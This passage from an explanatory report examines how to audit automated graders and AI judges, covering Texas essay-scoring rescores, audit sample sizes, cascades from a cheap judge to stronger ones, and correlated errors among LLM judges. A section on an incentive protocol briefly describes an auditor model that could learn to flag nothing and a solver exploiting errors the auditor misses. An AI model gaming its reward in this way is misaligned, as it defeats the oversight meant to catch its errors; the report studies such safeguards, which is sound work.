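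The second dispute was about rescoring. Parents and districts can ask for a person to rescore a response. The fee is $50, which the state waives if the score rises. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. The year before, scores rose on about 43% of the more than 4,600 tests it submitted. Statewide, scores changed on nearly 6,200 of roughly 21,600 rescored tests, out of more than 3 million reading tests taken.

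These percentages are not error rates for the engine. Districts pay for failed requests, so they choose tests whose scores they expect to rise. Scores cannot fall on review, so the percentages leave out every case in which the engine scored an answer too high. Some of the requests also concerned answers that people had originally scored.

Rescoring even a random selection of essays would raise many scores. On the 2024 random sample, the engine and people gave different ideas scores to about 46% of essays, though their average scores were nearly equal. If people gave the higher score in about half of those cases, rescoring would raise the ideas score of about 23% of randomly chosen essays. So 35% is not surprising for tests that a district picked by hand.

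The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and scores rose on 85% of them, nearly 40% by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade requests. Confident errors from a shared cause tend to cluster, as Lakkaraju and colleagues argued, and a fault in scoring one question would produce a similar pattern. The districts could also have produced it by choosing unusually carefully which tests to send. Comparing the engine's scores with people's scores on randomly chosen third-grade essays would separate the two explanations.

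A Texas court ruled for the state in July 2025, noting that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" A random audit with one reader per answer has the same limitation. Texas therefore has two people read every essay sent for human scoring, and an expert decides when their scores are more than a point apart.

In Massachusetts, a machine gave wrong scores to roughly 1,400 essays on the 2025 state tests, and the errors were discovered because a teacher noticed them. A random audit of one essay in ten would include about 140 of those essays on average. But reviewers who expect an engine to differ from people on thousands of essays could easily mistake another 140 for ordinary disagreement. The teacher had the advantage of knowing the students and what they could write. Complaints are a good way to find a particular fault, even though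 they don't measure the error rate well.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose a fraction $r$ of verdicts are confident errors, and reviewers always recognize an error when they see one. A random audit of $n$ verdicts misses every confident error with probability $(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

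The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Finding an error that occurs in 1% of cases takes about 300 audits, and finding one that occurs in 0.1% takes about 3,000. Conversely, if an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%.

An error confined to one kind of case is much harder to find in a general sample. Third-grade essays made up 3.7% of the responses in spring 2024, so a fault that affected 1% of them would affect only 0.037% of all responses. Auditors sampling from the whole test would need to check about 8,100 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If they sampled only third-grade essays, they would need to check 300. Texas samples every question separately and had people score about 30,000 randomly chosen third-grade essays, which is enough to turn up a fault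 that affects one essay in 10,000, although people might not recognize it as a fault.

Measuring an error rate takes more cases than seeing a single error, but confidence scores can reduce the number even when they are badly calibrated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sort answers into bands by confidence, audit a random sample from each band, and weight each band's accuracy by its share of all answers:

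$$\hat\theta=\sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of answers in band $j$ and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy the audit finds there. The estimate is right on average however unreliable the confidence scores are, because they only decide which band an answer goes into.

Choi and colleagues tested two ways of dividing an audit among confidence bands, using GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which the model got 80.54% of questions right. In 5,000 simulated audits of each kind, with 200 answers checked per audit, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when the number checked in each band was proportional to the band's size, and 4.56 points when it was the same for every band. Equal numbers do worse because most answers fall in a few high-confidence bands, which then get too few checks. By the standard formula, a plain random sample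 of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helps a little with proportional numbers but hurts a lot with equal ones.

An AI judge could in theory reduce the number of human labels needed. If it passes a share $q$ of a model's answers, and people have found that it passes right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $\alpha$, the model's true accuracy is $(q-\alpha)/(s-\alpha)$. For example, if the judge passes 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the model is right 80% of the time, the judge passes 88% of the answers. The formula correctly gives (0.88 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.80.

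The weakness is the denominator, because dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any sampling error in the other figures. This judge is right on 84% of answers, yet by the paper's formula, calibrating it would take almost four times as many human labels as auditing the model directly. Claude Sonnet 5 had this problem when it judged GPT-5.5, with 84% accuracy and a fourfold increase in labels. Even assuming unlimited free calls to the judge, only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge saved any human labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

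### Reviewing every flagged answer and some of the rest

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the Texas scheme for training AI systems. A solver model answers a question, and an auditor model flags the answer if it seems wrong. A more expensive judge, such as a person, reviews every flagged answer and a random share $\rho$ of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither model has access to it.

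If random review finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward. Without this check, the auditor could learn to flag nothing, because nobody would find the errors it missed. Answers that the judge has not reviewed must not enter the training data as verified.

The reviewed answers include all of the flagged ones and few of the others, so they are not a fair sample. The method corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each reviewed answer by one over its chance of review. A flagged answer counts once, and an unflagged answer reviewed with probability 0.1 counts ten times.

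Suppose an auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and 40 of those are wrong. Of the 900 it leaves unflagged, 45 are wrong too, so the true error rate is 8.5%. With $\rho=0.1$, the judge reviews the 100 flagged answers and a random sample of about 90 others, and finds 40 errors in the first group and perhaps 4 or 5 in the second. The error rate among reviewed answers is about 23%, far above the true rate, and treating every unreviewed answer as correct would give about 4%, roughly half the true rate. Counting each error in the random sample ten times gives an expected total of 40 + 4.5 × 10 = 85 errors in 1,000 answers, which matches the true number.

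The drawback is high variance. The number of unflagged errors that the judge reviews varies by about 2 either way, and the weight turns this into 20 errors, so the estimate is 8.5% give or take 2 points. At $\rho=0.01$ the method is nearly useless on a batch this small. The judge finds no unflagged error 64% of the time, which gives an estimate of 4%, and exactly one 29% of the time, which gives 14%. The estimates average 8.5% only over many batches.

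Correcting errors and measuring them require different samples. A reviewer who wants to correct as many answers as possible should start with the flagged ones, of which 40% are wrong. But to measure the overall error rate as precisely as possible with 190 reviews, about 150 should go to unflagged answers, which make up nine tenths of the total and account for most of the uncertainty. If a pipeline sends nearly all its reviews to doubtful cases, it will correct many errors, but its operators will know little about the errors it accepts, and they need that information before they can decide to suspend a judge.

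Random review also deters bad answers only if the penalty is large enough. If the judge is always right, a bad answer leaves the solver worse off on average when the chance of review times the penalty exceeds the gain from that answer. If the solver finds a kind of error that the auditor never flags, the chance of review falls to $\rho$. At $\rho=0.01$, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested this protocol. Their experiments use programming problems, where software tests can check every answer.

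### Stated confidence in AI exam graders

The Texas confidence model uses human scores to learn when the scoring engine is likely to be wrong. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested confidence signals for general-purpose language models used as graders and found that the models' stated confidence was the best calibrated. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.197 for small models to 0.142 for large ones. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-OSS-120B's ECE changed by less than 0.01 on each dataset between its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

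Even if a model's confidence is well calibrated on average, a school could accept few of its grades without review. With at most 10% errors allowed among accepted grades, the large models could use their stated confidence to decide an average of 31% of the school science answers, 17% of the electronics answers and 4% of the long chemistry answers. Using agreement between five runs instead, they could decide less than 1% on every dataset, because nearly all the verdicts were unanimous and agreement could not rank them.

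Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting thresholds relative to the scores a model produces, since almost all of them are high. Texas does this by using percentiles, which make the number of reviews predictable but don't limit the errors among accepted grades.

### Why the second grader should not see the first grade

An audit finds errors only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the machine. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading law exams, cites studies in which people who graded an exam second were drawn toward a grade they had already seen. If seeing the machine's score led reviewers to accept half of its errors, an audit would need twice as many cases to have the same chance of finding an error. Worse, the estimated error rate would be half the true rate, and a larger sample would not fix that.

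Texas avoids the problem by not showing human scorers the engine's score. The two scores are therefore independent, and the agency can use the human scores both to check the engine and to retrain it.

Blind grading takes more work, because the reviewer has to grade the answer from scratch instead of checking a proposed grade. German law does not require it even for state law exams, where a second examiner may see the first grade. Nagl recommends that examiners who work with an AI grader form their own view of an answer before looking at the AI's proposed grade.

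A single blind reader is still an unreliable standard. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Several independent readers on a smaller sample can therefore be more useful than one reader on a large one, particularly for deciding which of two graders is wrong. Some testing programs also mix in answers with known scores to detect when a reader has become too strict or too lenient.

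Nagl would send an answer to an examiner, however confident the AI grader is, if the answer takes an approach the rubric doesn't cover, contradicts itself, or falls near the pass mark. In one Polish study, an AI grader with the official criteria and solution gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three AI-written legal judgments that the exam committee had failed with 8 to 37 points. An examiner who read those three without seeing the AI's scores would not have had to overrule a high score. According to Nagl, no one has yet tested whether examiners on law exams would overrule a confident, wrong proposal when they see one.

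## The JEV judge: what happens when a stronger AI reviews confident errors

Human review is slow and expensive, so many pipelines send doubtful verdicts to a stronger AI instead. Two studies from the fall of 2026 tested this with JEV, a judge made by TypeSafe AI. JEV reads the instructions, the material to judge and a list of permitted answers, and returns only a probability for each answer, without an explanation. The largest probability serves as its confidence.

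*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts JEV's price at about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, against about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A typical verdict took 0.15 seconds with JEV and 1.89 seconds with GPT-6. A pipeline can therefore use JEV to judge everything and send GPT-6 only the cases where JEV has low confidence. JEV's confident errors then go uncorrected, and whether this matters depends on how many there are and whether GPT-6 would have corrected them.

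### Confident errors, judge by judge

Li and colleagues compared JEV with 16 other judges. The language models among them received the same instructions as JEV and had to give a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. The main tests were 1,500 response pairs from RewardBench (covering chat, safety and reasoning), the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and 3,000 answers from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

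JEV tied GPT-6 on RewardBench, with 92.5% of verdicts right, and came close on HaluEval (87.3% against 88.4%). On JudgeBench it fell far behind, with 78.6% against 93.1%. JEV does well when the text shows which verdict is right, but badly when the judge has to work something out. On logic puzzles it was right 68.4% of the time, against 95.9% for GPT-6.

The table shows how often each language model was wrong when its confidence was at least 0.9, and what share of its errors it made with confidence that high. It leaves out HaluEval, where many of the labels are wrong.

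| Judge | RewardBench: wrong when confident | RewardBench: share of errors that were confident | JudgeBench: wrong when confident | JudgeBench: share of errors that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.1% | 21% | 6.5% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 41% | 2.0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 46% | 2.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.2% | 38% | 2.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 2.2% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 53% | 22.2% | 36% |
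| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.0% | 14% | 14.3% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 11% | 9.2% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | 14% | 2.8% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3% | 53% | 10.1% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 70% | 18.8% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.2% | 33% | 22.8% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 7.8% | 73% | 19.3% | 67% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1.1% | 6% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.9% | 19% | 19.2% | 39% |

A threshold of 0.9 would miss 21% of JEV's errors on RewardBench, 41% of GPT-6's and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These shares can be misleading. GPT-6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 46 confident errors, and Gemini's share is higher only because it made fewer errors overall. GPT-4.1 mini's share on JudgeBench is 3%, but the model reached 0.9 on only 28 of the 350 pairs and got four of those wrong. Qwen3.6's shares are low partly because the study counts failed calls as errors.

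Counting confident errors as a share of all cases avoids these problems. JEV made confident errors on 1.6% of RewardBench pairs, and GPT-6 made them on 3.1%. On JudgeBench, JEV had the higher rate, at 2.6% compared with 1.7% for GPT-6.

Showing a judge the same two responses in the opposite order can expose some of its confident errors, because if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of the 1,850 pairs, but only three of those original verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 77, of which 40 were that confident, and Qwen3.5 changed 187, of which 131 were. Averaging the two orders, as SCOPE does, raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5, but didn't improve it for JEV. Swapping the order requires no labels, but it can't expose errors that the judge makes in both orders.

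### Escalating the hesitant verdicts

Li and colleagues tested a cascade that averages JEV's confidence over both orders of a pair. If the average is below a threshold, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict is final. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others.

JEV decided 68.5% of those pairs itself and passed the rest, which contained 85% of its errors, to GPT-6. This cascade was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

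It may seem odd that a cascade can beat its own reviewer. On escalated cases the two give the same verdict, so any difference must come from the accepted ones. Let $a$ be the number of accepted cases that only the first judge gets right, $b$ the number that only the reviewer would get right, and $n$ the number of all cases. Then

$$\text{cascade accuracy}-\text{reviewer accuracy}=\frac{a-b}{n}.$$

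The gain of 0.93 points is 15 pairs out of 1,610. It may not be real, because when people regraded a sample of disputed RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels, they agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. The evidence for the saving in fees is stronger.

Cases that both judges get wrong drop out of the formula, so a cascade can match its reviewer exactly and still accept many confident errors.

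Li and colleagues also ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs, under a plan they fixed before calling any model. They chose each set's threshold using 100 of its labeled pairs, which gave 0.95 for one set and 0.99 for the other. On the remaining 570 pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. It escalated 93% of JEV's errors, which left about ten among the accepted verdicts. Since the cascade and GPT-6 were equally accurate, GPT-6 must have made as many errors on the accepted pairs as JEV did.

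The threshold has to suit the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the reviewer, the 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench.

### What GPT-6 would have done with the confident verdicts

GPT-6 judged all the RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval cases, including those where the cascade would have accepted JEV's verdict. The next table compares the two judges on cases where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9. GPT-6's errors are calculated from the cascade's gain or loss on each dataset.

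| Dataset | Verdicts accepted from JEV | JEV's errors | GPT-6's errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,130 | 20 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| HaluEval | 2,491 | 171 | 165 |

Measured against the labels, JEV made 198 errors in 3,744 accepted verdicts, and GPT-6 would have made 208. Sending all of these confident verdicts to GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much, would have added ten errors.

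GPT-6's review is less useful when JEV is more confident. When JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 cases JEV got wrong. JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 2,332 cases, and both judges scored 97.8% on them. They were both right or both wrong on all but two of these cases, so GPT-6 would have fixed one error, introduced another, and left about 50 uncorrected.

In some of those 50 cases, both judges are probably right and the label is wrong, because 171 of JEV's 198 confident errors come from HaluEval, which has many wrong labels. A pipeline can't use GPT-6 to tell these cases from real shared mistakes, because GPT-6 confirms JEV's verdict in both.

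JudgeBench is the exception in the table, since GPT-6 would have cut the confident errors from seven to four. A stronger reviewer can correct a confident error if it can work out the answer and the first judge can't, as one JudgeBench problem shows. The problem is to find how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed, which is about 345 meters. One response picks 345 after a flawed derivation, and the other ends at 270. JEV gave the wrong response a probability of 0.91, while GPT-6 gave the right one 0.94.

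### Elaborate wrong answers and prose without a reference

Confident errors became much more common when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, presents the same right and wrong answers in three styles, from concise text to detailed text with formatting. JEV was right on 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, but on 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell less, from 91.8% to 90.1%.

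At a threshold of 0.9, JEV would have decided 720 of the 1,500 pairs whose wrong answer was elaborate, and it would have got 57 of them wrong. That is an error rate of 7.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs in matching styles. GPT-6 would have made 42 errors on the same 720 pairs, so escalating them all would remove a net 15 errors, or one for every 48 reviews.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 works about as well. JEV made only five errors in the 354 verdicts that met this threshold, and the cascade matched GPT-6, but GPT-6 had to judge 76% of the pairs. A developer who expects long, polished wrong answers, as in reinforcement learning against a judge that rewards them, should use examples of such answers to choose the threshold.

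No confidence threshold helped when the judges assessed prose without a reference. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 chatbot responses and asked them to identify, from their own knowledge, which ones contained false claims. According to human labels, half did. JEV was right on 53.5% of the responses with an average confidence of 0.91, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% with 0.94, and GPT-5.4 on 56.0% with 0.96. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, so confidence did not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

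GPT-6 did not take this test and might have done better. But GPT-5.4 had almost no advantage over JEV here, despite being far stronger on JudgeBench (90.9% against 78.6%). The same three judges were right on 69% to 70% of 400 summaries when they could compare each summary with its source document. The two sets of texts differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference in accuracy. But one would expect this result if the judges lacked facts rather than reasoning ability.

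### How often other judges repeat a confident error

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured shared errors directly. They tested JEV and Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same kind with public weights. The Decider was about as accurate as JEV on Li and colleagues' main tests (89.0% vs. 88.3%). The other judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three cheap, fast models that the paper calls "flash-tier".

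Each judge made about 5,000 judgments on nine panels, which are sets of texts that humans have scored. On two panels, of chemistry answers and health advice, the judges decided whether a text met a criterion. On the other seven, they mostly rated texts on a scale of three to five levels. Those seven cover learners' essays, dialogues, assistants' replies and long answers to questions.

For each of the seven rating panels, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which JEV was most confident, 84 in all. The three other judges had given 252 verdicts on those cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) matched JEV's wrong answer.

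That figure needs a baseline, because judges that are too strict will often give the same low score. Suppose people rated an essay's vocabulary 4 and JEV rated it 3. Luna's baseline is the share of 3s it gave to the other essays whose vocabulary people rated 4. If that share is half, Luna would repeat JEV's error half the time even if the two judges' mistakes on particular essays were unrelated. Averaged over the 252 verdicts, the baseline was 50.3%. It already accounts for general strictness, so the other 46 points must come from something about the particular cases.

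The other judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against a baseline of 47.9%. Thirty-four of their verdicts differed from the Decider's, but 20 of those were no better, because they scored learners' essays even further below the human score than the Decider had.

Only ten of the 252 verdicts disagreed with JEV's confident errors. A pipeline that ran all three judges and flagged every case where any of them disagreed with JEV would therefore have caught at most ten of the 84 errors, at a cost at least several dozen times JEV's.

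More reasoning and stronger models changed little. With high reasoning effort, the flash-tier judges repeated 97.2% of JEV's confident errors. More expensive models, one from each of the three companies, repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. The baselines stayed near 50%.

The other judges also repeated JEV's errors most often when JEV was most confident. In its top confidence band, where a cascade accepts JEV's verdicts, 81% to 93% of the other judges' verdicts on its errors repeated its answer, depending on the panel. The gap to the baseline was also widest in this band.

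The human labels explain only part of this. Most of JEV's confident errors fell on cases where the raters had disagreed with each other, but the judges also repeated errors on cases where every rater agreed.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest another cause. The judges worked from rewritten criteria, while the raters had each benchmark's own instructions and may have followed conventions that the judges never saw. On six of the seven rating panels, JEV and the other three judges all scored lower, on average, than people did. If missing instructions are the cause, a stronger reviewer with the same rubric will make the same mistake, and the remedy is to supply the raters' instructions and some scored examples. Nobody has yet tested this remedy. The Decider's results are evidence that missing instructions aren't the full explanation, because in one setup it used the same rubric and matched human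 scores on the essays about as well as individual raters did.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts on cascades

Rao and Callison-Burch replayed cascades from JEV to the other judges and found almost no gain in accuracy. The largest improvement in any test with flash-tier reviewers was 2.7 points, with a threshold chosen and scored on the same cases. When they chose the threshold on half the texts and tested it on the other half, the cascades in the main experiment did worse than the best single judge on six of nine panels.

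This is because a cascade can beat its reviewer only through accepted cases that JEV gets right and the reviewer gets wrong. The best cascade on each rating panel had at most 14 such cases. When JEV and the reviewer make the same mistakes, they also get the same cases right, so the numerator in the formula for the cascade's gain stays close to zero.

The Decider's cascades gained no more than 1.7 points with flash-tier reviewers, but for a different reason, which is that adding a weaker reviewer to a good judge doesn't help. On the essays, a cascade from the Decider to Gemini beat Gemini alone by 17.4 points, but the Decider alone, with a slightly different form of question, did better than the cascade.

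Li and colleagues sound more optimistic partly because they compare the cascade with GPT-6, the cascade's own reviewer, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with the best single judge available. On Li and colleagues' 1,610 test pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 93.0% alone, higher than GPT-6. The cascade beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points but beat those two models by only 0.4, well within the range that Rao and Callison-Burch found.

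The tasks differ too. Many JudgeBench pairs depend on mathematics, code or logic, where a reasoning model can work out the right answer, but it can't calculate whether three people would rate a dialogue 2 or 3 for how interesting it is. GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. JEV had low confidence in most of these wrong answers, so they went to GPT-6 and the cascade worked.

The studies' findings on cost agree. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main experiment, a cascade starting with JEV could match the most accurate of the other AI judges at less than half the cost on seven of the nine panels. Escalation is a good way to get a strong judge's accuracy for less money, provided that the first judge's confidence is low on the cases it tends to get wrong. It also brings in the strong judge's own confident errors.

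A threshold chosen by comparison with the reviewer can even hide those errors. Li and colleagues accept a threshold if the cascade is at most two points less accurate than the reviewer on a set of labeled cases, so errors that both judges make don't count against it. On the prose without references, JEV was right on only 53.5% of cases, but that was only half a point below GPT-4.1 mini. With that reviewer, the simplest version of the rule would let JEV decide every case. The rule in *Trust or Escalate* would not allow this, because it limits disagreement with people.

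### What a jury adds

A jury of judges is another common safeguard. If nine judges make independent errors, a majority will rarely be wrong. But when their errors are correlated, the jury is worth fewer votes than it has members. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, a jury of $k$ judges carries about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, and 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. However large $k$ becomes, $k_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6 in this case.

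Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, there was a significant winner when the judges were treated as independent, but not when the analysis allowed for shared errors.

Running one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated verdicts from a MiniMax model had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71, so five of them were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. For Qwen3 models, the correlation was above 0.94. Going from one Qwen3-1.7B vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is weak evidence against juries in general, because voting can't be expected to correct a judge that is wrong more than half the time. The more important finding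 for a developer is that mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

Juries can still raise average accuracy a little, as a majority vote did on JudgeBench for Tian and colleagues, but in Rao and Callison-Burch's study no jury was significantly more accurate than the best of its candidate members. Juries are least useful for confident errors, because that is where their members are most likely to be wrong together.

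### Whether agreement shows that a verdict is right

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes/no cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are right on about 70% and both are wrong on about 10%, so they are right only 87% of the time when they agree. The error rate among agreed verdicts roughly doubles, yet the judges agree more often, which makes the result look more trustworthy.

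*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined such agreement across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing both a judge and its reviewer with better models may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion they share.

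Shared errors also distort scores. Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. On the 20% that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge then passes 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72% of the weaker model's answers, overestimating its accuracy by 12 percentage points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for every judge they tested. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

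A model's agreement with itself is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though each used their own prompt.

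Part of this agreement didn't depend on the content of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of them. Like swapping two responses, shuffling is an easy way to expose false confidence in a multiple-choice verdict.

Ding then asked three Claude models the same questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten. Ding estimated that chance would produce the same wrong option 38% of the time, by shuffling the wrong answers among the questions while preserving each model's preference for particular letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on only 12 questions, and their agreement exceeded chance by too little to be statistically significant. These samples are tiny and a few of the reference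 answers may be wrong, but the results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' much larger study.

Ding's data also show that escalating hesitant verdicts can lower accuracy. A cascade that sent low-agreement questions from cheaper models to more expensive ones answered at most 36% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini alone and 33% for GPT-4.1 alone. The most expensive model was the most consistent but no more accurate, so escalating to it added cost and errors. Before using a reviewer, a developer needs to know that it is more accurate than the first judge on the cases it will receive.

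Agreement does have uses. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as the answers reached a consensus cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate. Disagreement is also a good reason to send a case to a person. But methods that look for inconsistency can't find errors a model makes consistently. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which such methods did worse than chance on such errors.

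Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that the judges share, but the set has to include enough confident verdicts. On RewardBench, 1.8% of the verdicts that JEV's cascade accepted were wrong. By the formula for random audits, a reviewer would have to check about 170 accepted verdicts for a 95% chance of seeing even one such error. Li and colleagues needed only a hundred labeled cases to choose a threshold at which the cascade performed about as well as GPT-6, but that is too few to measure the errors that JEV and GPT-6 share.

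## A grader that passes almost everything: deciding when to stop trusting a judge

A set of trusted examples can also show that a judge is barely worth consulting. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged each comment as valid or invalid. People labeled all 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

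Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, so a pipeline that relied on one of them would let through more than three quarters of the invalid comments. The judges also gave no confidence scores, so the pipeline would have no threshold to apply.

Overall accuracy hides this because so few of the comments are invalid. The table applies each judge's two rates to the 5,973 labeled comments.

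| Judge | Valid comments passed | Invalid comments caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| A rule that passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more invalid comments than any other judge but has the lowest accuracy in the table. A rule that doesn't read the comments at all has the highest accuracy.

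Voting helped a little when a few judges could overrule the rest. A simple majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four "invalid" votes out of 14 were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid comments that all 14 judges passed.

### Judging without an answer key

The Singapore judges saw the task, the program and the test results, but no approved feedback to compare the comments with. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found the same leniency in three languages. Adding a reference answer to the prompt changed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought the judge closer to human graders.

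A newer and stronger judge also needs the answer key, though it makes different errors. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked six systems 755 questions about solar-cell research whose answers could be computed from a database. Each system answered every question, and 20.4% of the answers were right.

| Judge | Material supplied | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy the judge reports |
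|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved documents | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without the key, Qwen3-8B was far too lenient, while Opus 5.5 rejected almost a third of the correct answers. The second row shows why a plausible total is poor evidence that a judge works. Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, which was very close to the true share because the correct answers it rejected (6.8% of all answers) nearly canceled out the wrong ones it accepted (7.1%).

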